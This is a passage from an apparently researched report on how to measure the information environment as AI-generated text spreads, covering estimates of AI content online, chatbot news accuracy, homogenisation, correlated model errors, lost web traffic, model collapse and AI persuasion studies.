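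Simple triggers will sometimes stop a harmless project. They can also miss the places that most need protection. Currie pointed out that large parts of the United States have no official monitors for fine particles, including some where estimated pollution is high. If a regulator treats a missing measurement as clean air, a trigger will never apply there. The regulator would do better to use estimates from models until someone installs a monitor.

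## What the information environment is and how to measure it

Researchers don't fully agree on what the term "information environment" covers, and they are still working out what to measure in it. Air regulators, by contrast, know what a monitor would measure even where they don't have one.

### Definitions and metaphors

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) tries to build scientific consensus about threats to public information. An article on its work, Foreign Press' *The Global Information Environment is at Risk*, defines the global information environment as all the individuals, organisations and systems that "collect, process, disseminate, or act on information". The US military has used a definition with the same four verbs. Small Wars Journal's *Making Sense of the Information Environment* calls that definition a useful baseline but criticises it for not explaining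 what the verbs mean, who does these things or how they depend on each other.

Alicia Wanless, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the information environment more fully in EUvsDisinfo's interview *Disinformation is one problem among many in the information environment* (2024). She says it consists of people, the means they use to process information, what they produce with those means, and the relationships among all of these.

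Both definitions include people, and therefore much of what they think and do. An assessor has to separate causes from effects, so it is better to define the environment as only the sources, channels and tools people learn from. Beliefs and trust are then things the environment affects, much as the state of a river affects its fish. This definition doesn't establish what makes an environment healthy. Some politicians and researchers use the term "information integrity", but Yadav, Wanless and Lai find that it also lacks a consistent definition.

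An *infodemic* is something narrower. Simon and Camargo (2024) trace the word to 2002 and the SARS outbreak that followed, and say it became popular in 2020 as a name for false information about COVID-19. The World Health Organization, as quoted in a University of Birmingham blog, defines an infodemic as "too much information including false or misleading information" during a disease outbreak, and adds that it causes confusion, risky behaviour and mistrust. An assessor who uses the term therefore assumes the harm that the assessment is supposed to measure.

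In *Are We Really Living in an 'Infodemic'?*, Camargo and Simon (2021) argue that the term "infodemic" lacks scientific support and may do more harm than good. The longer article behind that piece, *Autopsy of a metaphor*, argues that information does not spread like a virus, because people catch a virus without choosing to but can doubt a claim, ignore it, or pass it on as a joke. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Camargo and Simon recommend plainer terms such as "false information" and "propaganda".

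*Information pollution* usually means false, irrelevant or low-quality material mixed in with what people read. This metaphor is closer to environmental assessment, but it also simplifies too much. A kilogram of nitrogen adds the same amount to a river whoever discharges it, while the effect of a false sentence depends on who reads it and whether they believe it. The metaphor also covers only what is added, so it leaves out losses, such as when a local newspaper closes because AI assistants have drawn away its readers.

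### Five things an assessor could protect

The accuracy of public information is the most obvious valued component, but there are at least four others.

| Valued component | Possible indicator | What the indicator leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of what people are told | Errors in a sample of answers or articles | How many people saw each error and believed it |
| Diversity of sources and views | How similar texts are to each other | Whether similar texts disagree, and who reads the unusual ones |
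| Supply of original reporting | Articles containing facts that nobody had published before | How much those facts matter |
| Ability to tell where content comes from | How often publishers disclose AI use | Whether readers can tell without a label |
| Warranted trust | How closely people's trust in a source matches its reliability | Why people trust it |

Two studies seem to conflict on the accuracy of AI text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English-language websites from August 2022 to May 2025 and found no significant link between the share of AI text in a month's sample and the rate of false statements. But *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) found invented claims in 41 percent of newspaper articles that a detector labelled AI-generated.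 Those articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain such claims as articles labelled human. Both results could be right. Monthly averages can easily hide a modest effect, and the human-written websites may have been no more accurate than the AI ones, which is less likely for newspapers.

Dolezal and colleagues measured diversity and found that AI texts were 33 percent more similar to each other in meaning than human texts were. Similarity also tended to be higher in months with more AI text, although anything else that grew steadily over the same period would show the same pattern. The measure compares topics more than opinions, so two articles that reach opposite conclusions about a new tax could still score as similar.

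Counting the council meetings that reporters attend would measure original reporting better than the share of AI text does. That share is a poor indicator because a journalist can investigate a story for a week and let AI write it up, or rewrite a press release by hand.

Disclosure is easier to check. Of 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues examined by hand, 7 told readers about the AI.

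Trust is harder to interpret because a fall in trust is a loss only if the sources deserve to be trusted. The University of Oxford reports that 37 percent of people surveyed in 48 markets trust most news, the lowest share since the series began in 2015. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 44 percent of people who use chatbots for news trust the news chatbots provide, compared with 17 percent of people who don't use them for news. This gap doesn't show which group is right. It also doesn't show that using chatbots builds trust, since people who already trust them are more likely to start using them for news.

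The IPIE's Scientific Panel on Indexing the Information Environment is working on indexes of the quality and reliability of sources and platforms. A single index for all five components would require someone to decide how much each component matters, which is also a weakness of New Jersey's count of neighbourhood burdens. If every newspaper adopted the same very accurate assistant, accuracy would rise and diversity would fall, but the total score might not change.

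### How much text AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate comes from running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The archive leaves out pages behind logins and many of the major social media platforms, and the study also excluded pages with very little text.

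A detector is a program that looks for patterns of wording typical of AI. It misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text, but researchers can correct for both errors if they know how often each occurs:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of pages. If it mistakenly flags 5 percent of human pages and catches 70 percent of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is (20 − 5) ÷ (70 − 5), or about 23 percent.

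Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. To find the false-positive rate, they ran the detectors on pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. It caught 72 percent of AI text in one English test but only 36 percent in a test of other languages. Their narrow 95 percent interval for the overall share, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, depends on assumptions about how well the detectors work on today's pages.

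The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and main detector but got a much lower figure. It found significant signs of AI in 10 percent of the English-language pages sampled from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8 percent a month later for pages entirely in English.

Missed pages explain little of this gap. Correcting for a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 72 percent raises Pew's estimate from 10 percent to about 13 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from different rules about which pages to include and how strong the signs of AI writing must be for a page to count. Pew set its cut-off to match a commercial version of the detector. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the two versions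 agreed on 96 percent of pages. Because most pages are human-written, the two would agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The share is higher among new pages. Pew found signs of AI in 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date. The marketing firm Graphite found that primarily AI-generated articles have made up about half of new English-language articles since early 2025. It ran three detectors on a sample of 55,400 pages, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

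The figures may also be too low because detection methods miss text from newer AI models. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) estimates that the share of newly archived websites made mostly of AI text rose from 2 percent in late 2022 to 25 percent in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9 percent in early 2026. The fall may not be real. In September 2026, He and Govindan built 67 test sites with a commercial website builder, and their method missed every one. It also missed all the sites they made with several recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a smaller test, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free detector.

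Russell and colleagues ran a commercial detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1 percent as wholly or partly AI-generated. Some of the researchers work for the detector's maker, but an independent test found a false-positive rate of 0.08 percent. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false positives.

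| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---:|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles since early 2025 | about 50% |
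| He and Govindan | Newly archived sites made mostly of AI text, early 2026 | at least 20.9% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% |

These figures can't be averaged, because each answers a different question. An assessor should choose one definition and follow it over time.

### Tests of AI answers about news

The EBU (2025) reports that its study with the BBC covered 18 countries and 14 languages and found significant problems in 45 percent of answers. The rate varied widely between products. Gemini's was 76 percent, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. If each of the four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35 percent.

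The full report by the EBU and BBC describes improvements since an earlier BBC test, but warns that its results, which come from many broadcasters, are not directly comparable with that test. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, because the assistants compete with them for audiences. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies. The results were nine months old by then, so they are weak evidence of how current models perform.

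An error rate is also more informative when compared with that of the source people would otherwise use. If people leave a worse source for an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, they end up better informed. In the summer of 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Thirty questions on one subject are too few to rank products on news in general, but the result is a good reason not to treat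 every chatbot error as a loss of accuracy.

### How many people get news from AI

In a survey of almost 100,000 people by the Reuters Institute (2026), 10 percent said they used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025. Only 1 percent called AI their main source of news. With a sample that large, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise in weekly use. Use ranged from 17 percent in the youngest group to 5 percent in the oldest. Press Gazette reports that use did not increase in the UK or the US.

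In September 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reported a higher figure from a survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator. Much of the gap could come from how the surveys worded their questions. The Reuters Institute asked about weekly use of standalone chatbots, and a person who reads an AI summary above search results might answer no to that but yes to a broader question.

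Across 27 markets, 4 percent of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. Both figures are percentages of everyone surveyed, and only 9 percent used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share who said they always or often click through is about 44 percent (4 ÷ 9). People may overstate how often they click, so the survey can't show how many readers publishers lose.

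### Production and exposure

The hazard index for chemicals uses the dose people receive rather than the amount factories make. Production can be a very bad guide to exposure for information, too. The streaming service Deezer said in October 2026 that AI-generated tracks make up more than half of its uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

Even that share overstates how much people listen to AI tracks. In 2025, up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, for instance because someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that rate still held, streams of AI tracks by real listeners would be closer to 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its figures may not apply to services that promote them.

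Something similar, though less extreme, happens on the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and on 11.6 percent of pages on the most connected sites. The most connected sites hold about 4 percent of pages over the whole study period, but a reader who followed links at random would spend 30 percent of their time there. Real readers don't browse that way, so this is only a rough proxy for exposure. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 1.7 percent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3 percent at smaller ones.

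Search results are closer to what people see. Researchers He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. For 43.8 percent of them, at least one of the top ten results led to a site made mostly of AI text. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others. Graphite, however, found that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google. The studies used different search engines and counted different things, so both could be correct.

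Counting web pages can also understate exposure. A chatbot can answer a million people without adding a page to the web, and none of those answers will appear in Common Crawl. The companies that run the chatbots have the best records of these answers. Researchers without access to those records can ask volunteers to share what they see, though volunteers may not be typical. Researchers also need experiments or careful comparisons to learn what people came to believe, because even perfect exposure data would not show that.

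### Which baselines still exist

The natural baseline is the information environment before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An assessor who started measuring in August 2026 would find AI text on a quarter of web pages and treat that as normal, as fisheries scientists did with depleted fish stocks.

Some indicators cover the period before generative AI became widespread. The Oxford series on trust in news starts in 2015, although many things besides AI have changed since then. Researchers can use web archives to measure AI text from 2019 onwards, and could also use them to calculate the similarity of older texts. They could count original stories in old newspapers too, though this would be slow.

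Archives have gaps, though. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 38 percent of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023. If small local sites vanish faster than large ones, the surviving pages will give a misleading picture of the past.

Other baselines are permanently lost. Nobody can query the search engines of 2021 to see what they would have shown a particular person. The accuracy of chatbot answers has no useful earlier baseline, because few people used chatbots for news then, and the fair comparison would be with whatever they used instead. Researchers can also no longer test how well readers recognised AI text before they had seen much of it.

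The detectors also lack a reliable baseline for recent text. Researchers can measure false positives on pages from before 2022 because they know that people wrote them, but they can't be sure of this for newer pages. If human writers pick up habits from AI, detectors may start to flag their writing as AI-generated, and researchers would not discover these errors by testing on old pages.

It is easier to record a new baseline than to recover an old one. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports on AI answers by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. If researchers ask the same questions every month, keep the answers and record how many people use each product, an assessor in 2030 will at least be able to measure change since 2026.

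## Evidence that acceptable AI uses add up to harm

Counts of AI-generated text and wrong answers measure what people may encounter, but not the combined effect on them. Research on that effect has concentrated on four mechanisms. AI may make people's work more alike, cause separate systems to fail together, draw readers and contributors away from human sources, or degrade later models trained on its output.

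The evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. Researchers have measured the loss of visits and contributions on real websites, and for some sites they have reasonable estimates of how much of that loss AI caused. Narrowing and shared errors show up clearly in experiments and tests, but much less so in what people go on to write or believe. The feedback problem has appeared only in the laboratory.

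### Better stories that are more alike

In the best-known experiment on narrowing, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

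Writers who could get five AI ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness. Usefulness meant roughly whether the story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories in both AI groups were more alike than the stories people wrote without AI.

Doshi and Hauser measured this using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity scores among the unaided stories spanned about 8 points on a 100-point scale. One AI idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, or 10.7 percent of that span. The effect is modest, but a reviewer who read the stories one at a time would see only the improvement.

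Williams (2025), in *Generative AI's Other Environmental Problem*, compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains more from an extra animal than they lose from the damage. The incentives are similar, but a writer who accepts an AI suggestion doesn't use up other writers' ideas the way a cow uses up grass. Others can still write strange stories, and the range of stories narrows only if enough writers accept similar suggestions.

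All the writers in the experiment used the same model, so a market with many models might preserve more variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the models wrote metaphors about time, most of them compared it to a river.

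Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because two answers to the same request will share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still had similarity scores above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the convergence.

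Jiang and colleagues also had no human comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time may think of rivers too. Still, the concentration is real. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a new test on 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5 percent of the metaphors about time. They found that time was one of the least varied of twelve topics, and that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

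### What happens in people's finished work

People can reject or rewrite what a model suggests, so similar suggestions need not lead to similar work. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 online data-science contests between 2019 and mid-2026. After AI assistants arrived, the wording of the code became more similar, but the approaches to the problem did not.

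The clearest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that lets a programmer repeat a calculation exactly. Programmers already liked to use 42, a joke from a comic novel. By May 2026, 91.9 percent of submissions that set a seed used it. Burtch attributes this to contestants choosing the method themselves and leaving details such as the seed to the assistant. These contests also reward people for finding something their rivals missed, which may keep approaches more varied than they would be in ordinary office work.

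Burtch asks "what happens when many people adopt the same individually acceptable recommendation?" Probably very little would happen if they all used the same random seed, but it would matter more if they all used the same software library and it had a security flaw.

Other field studies may have measured text length rather than content. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, rechecked Liu's earlier finding that conservative users' comments on a Reddit forum had become more alike after late 2022. They replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, from any month and either political side. These substitutes reproduced 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. The conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, and the end of that trend showed up in the measure as a change in content.

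Answers on two technical question sites seemed to become more similar after ChatGPT's release, but the apparent similarity came from their having become longer. Doshi and Hauser's result held up better, persisting across three embedding models. One common way of correcting the scores reversed it, but Liu and Shu trace that reversal to the correction itself.

The largest body of evidence concerns AI use in scientific research. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million natural science papers for those that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but samples of AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. AI research tended to concentrate in areas with plentiful data.

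This finding compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that AI has narrowed science, though it is often taken to. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total. Their clustering around a few subjects would narrow science as a whole only if scientists gave up other subjects to do AI work. Most of the AI papers also used older forms of machine learning, so they are weak evidence about chatbots.

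The 2026 studies of language models have conflicting results. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that topic diversity was practically unchanged in physics and mathematics. Topic diversity fell faster after 2022 in the health and life sciences, but much of the similarity between those papers came from standard passages of text rather than their subjects. Computer science had been narrowing at a nearly constant rate, as researchers moved into areas such as deep learning.

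Some results suggest the opposite. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who adopted language models became 11.9 percent more likely to cite books and did not cite famous works more often. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists worked across a wider range of fields after 2022, but did not establish that AI was the cause. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that vocabulary has widened at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, but that the reuse of four-word phrases rose by about a tenth.

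Burtch's explanation fits much of this. Scientists who use AI to polish a paper still choose its subject, but the result may differ if they let AI choose that too. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas and found them more concentrated than human papers in the same areas, and closer to the literature the agents started from. Those ideas came from an experiment, so they would narrow science only if researchers pursued them.

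### Five systems that fail together

Suppose an editor puts a factual question to five AI systems and accepts the majority's answer. Each system is wrong 10 percent of the time, and each question has one right and one wrong answer. If the systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or 0.86 percent. If all five products run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time. The middle row below supposes that on 5 percent of questions something misleads all five systems at once, and that their other mistakes are independent.

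| How the systems fail | Each system wrong | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independently | 10% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| Together on 5% of questions, otherwise independently | 10% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A tester checking the systems one at a time will record 90 percent accuracy for every product in every row. To tell the rows apart, the tester has to ask all five the same questions and compare their mistakes.

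The total number of wrong answers is also the same in each row, an average of one for every two questions, so someone who asks only one assistant is no worse off when the systems fail together. Shared failures harm people who compare sources, and a public that relies on some people being right when others are wrong.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that relying on a shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can use a shared algorithm or its own less accurate method. The algorithm may be the better choice for each firm, yet the two can end up with weaker employees overall than if each had used its own method. When the algorithm overlooks a good applicant, both firms miss someone whom one of them might have noticed using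 its own method.

The model shows that such a loss is possible, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. It leaves the question open for other models.

### How often current models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

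They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Random ranking is a weak baseline, though, because all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants may have been unsuited to it.

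*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found shared errors when leading models from different companies judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. The middle row of the table above has a correlation of 0.47, so it may be more realistic than either extreme. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all the systems fail together.

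Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2 percent), about twice as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations between the models' failures. That count is small, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so the majority vote missed some correct answers that individual models gave.

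Not every pair of models fails together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found very high correlations among most of the models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini.

A deeper doubt is that these correlations may partly reflect how hard the questions are. Students who have never met will fail the same hard exam questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for the difficulty of each question and found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared. In some cases it became slightly negative. This criticism comes from within the field, since Raghavan helped develop the original theory of monoculture.

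However, Jo and colleagues had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. In a second experiment, they found little excess agreement when they studied only models of the same type, and more when they added different types for comparison. They could not determine which explanation was right for the leading models.

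The cause of the errors hardly matters to the editor with five systems, because the vote fails either way, but it matters more to a regulator. Requiring companies to build on different models would help if the errors come from shared training, but not if the questions are hard.

Shared errors must also reach people before they can harm the public. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It then looked for the models' influence on human forecasts of 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than the forecasters' growing knowledge of the truth could explain. However, the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also skilled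 and did better than the models, and less expert users might be more easily influenced.

### Fewer questions and fewer visits

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), which reports this unofficial count, says AI sped up the decline but was not its only cause. It points to layoffs at the site's owner in October 2023, but those came almost a year after ChatGPT's release, so they are poor evidence that the site was declining before then.

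A better test compares Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) used Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16 percent relative to these sites. In the published version (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), the estimated fall is 25 percent.

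This is good evidence that ChatGPT drew questions away from Stack Overflow, but it doesn't rule out other changes that affected only that site. A smaller site about Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, shows the risk of attributing such a fall to ChatGPT alone. Its annual questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that this fall began during a slump in the cryptocurrency market, and that an earlier slump had cut questions by 64 percent before ChatGPT existed.

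Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, make the strongest case against a general decline. They compared 26 Reddit communities for practical advice, such as legal or medical help, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 percent relative to those in the hobby communities. It did not seem that human-written posts had fallen and AI-written posts had made up the difference.

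Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same calculation for 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. They often found differences as large as the effects other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. Communities that answer questions out of curiosity, for instance, lost 18.3 percent of their posts after the launch, but they had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year.

Their result rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent, although they calculate that their method could reliably detect only falls of about 14 percent or more. It also concerns Reddit, where someone with a legal problem may still want to hear from a person who has had the same one. A programmer can run a chatbot's code to see whether it works, so both findings could be right.

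The best causal evidence about readers comes from Wikipedia. In May 2024 Google began showing AI summaries above ordinary search results in the United States, but not yet in Germany or France. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, and made the same comparison with French. English visits fell 5.45 percent relative to German visits and 4.82 percent relative to French visits. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

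The comparison assumes that English traffic would otherwise have moved with German and French traffic, as it did in the months before. The effect on searches with a summary is probably larger than 5 percent, because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google did not show a summary for every search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an estimate of about 15 percent for English Wikipedia.

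Publishers' losses are harder to attribute. In an industry survey that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* also cites, large publishers reported that visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down a median of 10 percent from a year earlier. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of changes in the news or in Google's rankings. AI summaries can also benefit some sites. Ibrahim and Zaki mention a study in which AI summaries increased comments by 12 percent on Reddit, which the summaries often cite.

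People who read a correct summary instead of visiting the source still learn what they wanted to know, and may save time. The loss of visits would harm public knowledge later, if publishers with less income employed fewer reporters or if Wikipedia attracted fewer editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite weaker evidence that editing fell after ChatGPT's release, but the effect of lost visits on reporting remains largely unmeasured. Losing 5 percent of its visits may not hurt Wikipedia, which depends on donations, but the same loss could close a newspaper that was barely covering its costs.

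Stack Overflow has more directly lost public answers, which thousands of other programmers could find and correct. A chatbot's answer usually stays in one person's conversation, so even if it is just as good, the next person has to ask again. It also never becomes part of the public text that future models could learn from.

### Models that learn from other models

If people publish less and more published text comes from AI, later models may learn increasingly from the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues tested the extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on ordinary text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and after several rounds the output made so little sense that a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits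 with different-coloured tails.

Rare material can be lost when one model learns from another's output, because that output is only a sample of what the first model learned. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts a model writes, and the next model learns from 1,000 of them. The chance that none contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and in that case the next model cannot recover it. A fact that appears in one text out of ten is practically certain to be in the sample.

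But Shumailov and colleagues threw away most or all of the original text at each step, which developers have no reason to do. When they kept 10 percent of it, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each model's output to it. Performance then stopped getting steadily worse.

They proved this for a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replace the last, and the first generation has an error of 1, the error after ten generations is 10. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the pile, and its contribution to the error is at most 1/10². The total is then at most

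1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 = 1.55

and it never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, Dohmatob and colleagues showed, also in a simplified mathematical setting, that even a small fixed share of artificial data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because a model's error may stay within a limit and still be higher than it would have been with human text alone.

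Outside the laboratory, developers can keep old archives, filter new pages and check some artificial data before using it, for example by running generated code. Models have continued to improve as AI text has spread across the web, so a rapid general collapse looks unlikely. Gradual loss of rare knowledge is harder to rule out, because the usual tests mostly cover well-known subjects. Filtering also depends on detectors, which already miss much of the text from newer models.

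### Elections and false beliefs

Before the many national elections of 2024, commentators warned that cheap AI fakes would mislead voters on a large scale. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that these fears were overblown. Their main reasons were that voters already see more political material than they can take in, that people who want false stories could always find them, and that campaign messages rarely change many votes. Making such material cheaper to produce therefore adds little to what people read and believe.

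This argument is strong for fakes because it distinguishes producing them from people seeing them. It applies less well to chatbots, since people who ask a question are already paying attention to the answer. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

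Lin and colleagues had recruited those voters to talk to a campaigning chatbot, which few people would do on their own. The effects of chatbots on opposite sides might also cancel out. Still, an effect on an election could go unnoticed. If AI changed the votes of one person in 500, an ordinary opinion poll with a 3-point margin of error could not detect it, but the change could decide a close race.

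AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then responded to their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99 percent of a sample of the model's claims as true.

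In a follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed a model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

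These experiments also used recruited participants, and committed believers may never ask a chatbot to challenge their beliefs. The results therefore do not show that AI has made the public better informed, just as the experiments on stories do not show that it has made literature duller. But they do give a reason to doubt that similar answers are always harmful. If every assistant gives the same accurate account of the moon landings, people's beliefs about them will become more alike because fewer people are wrong.

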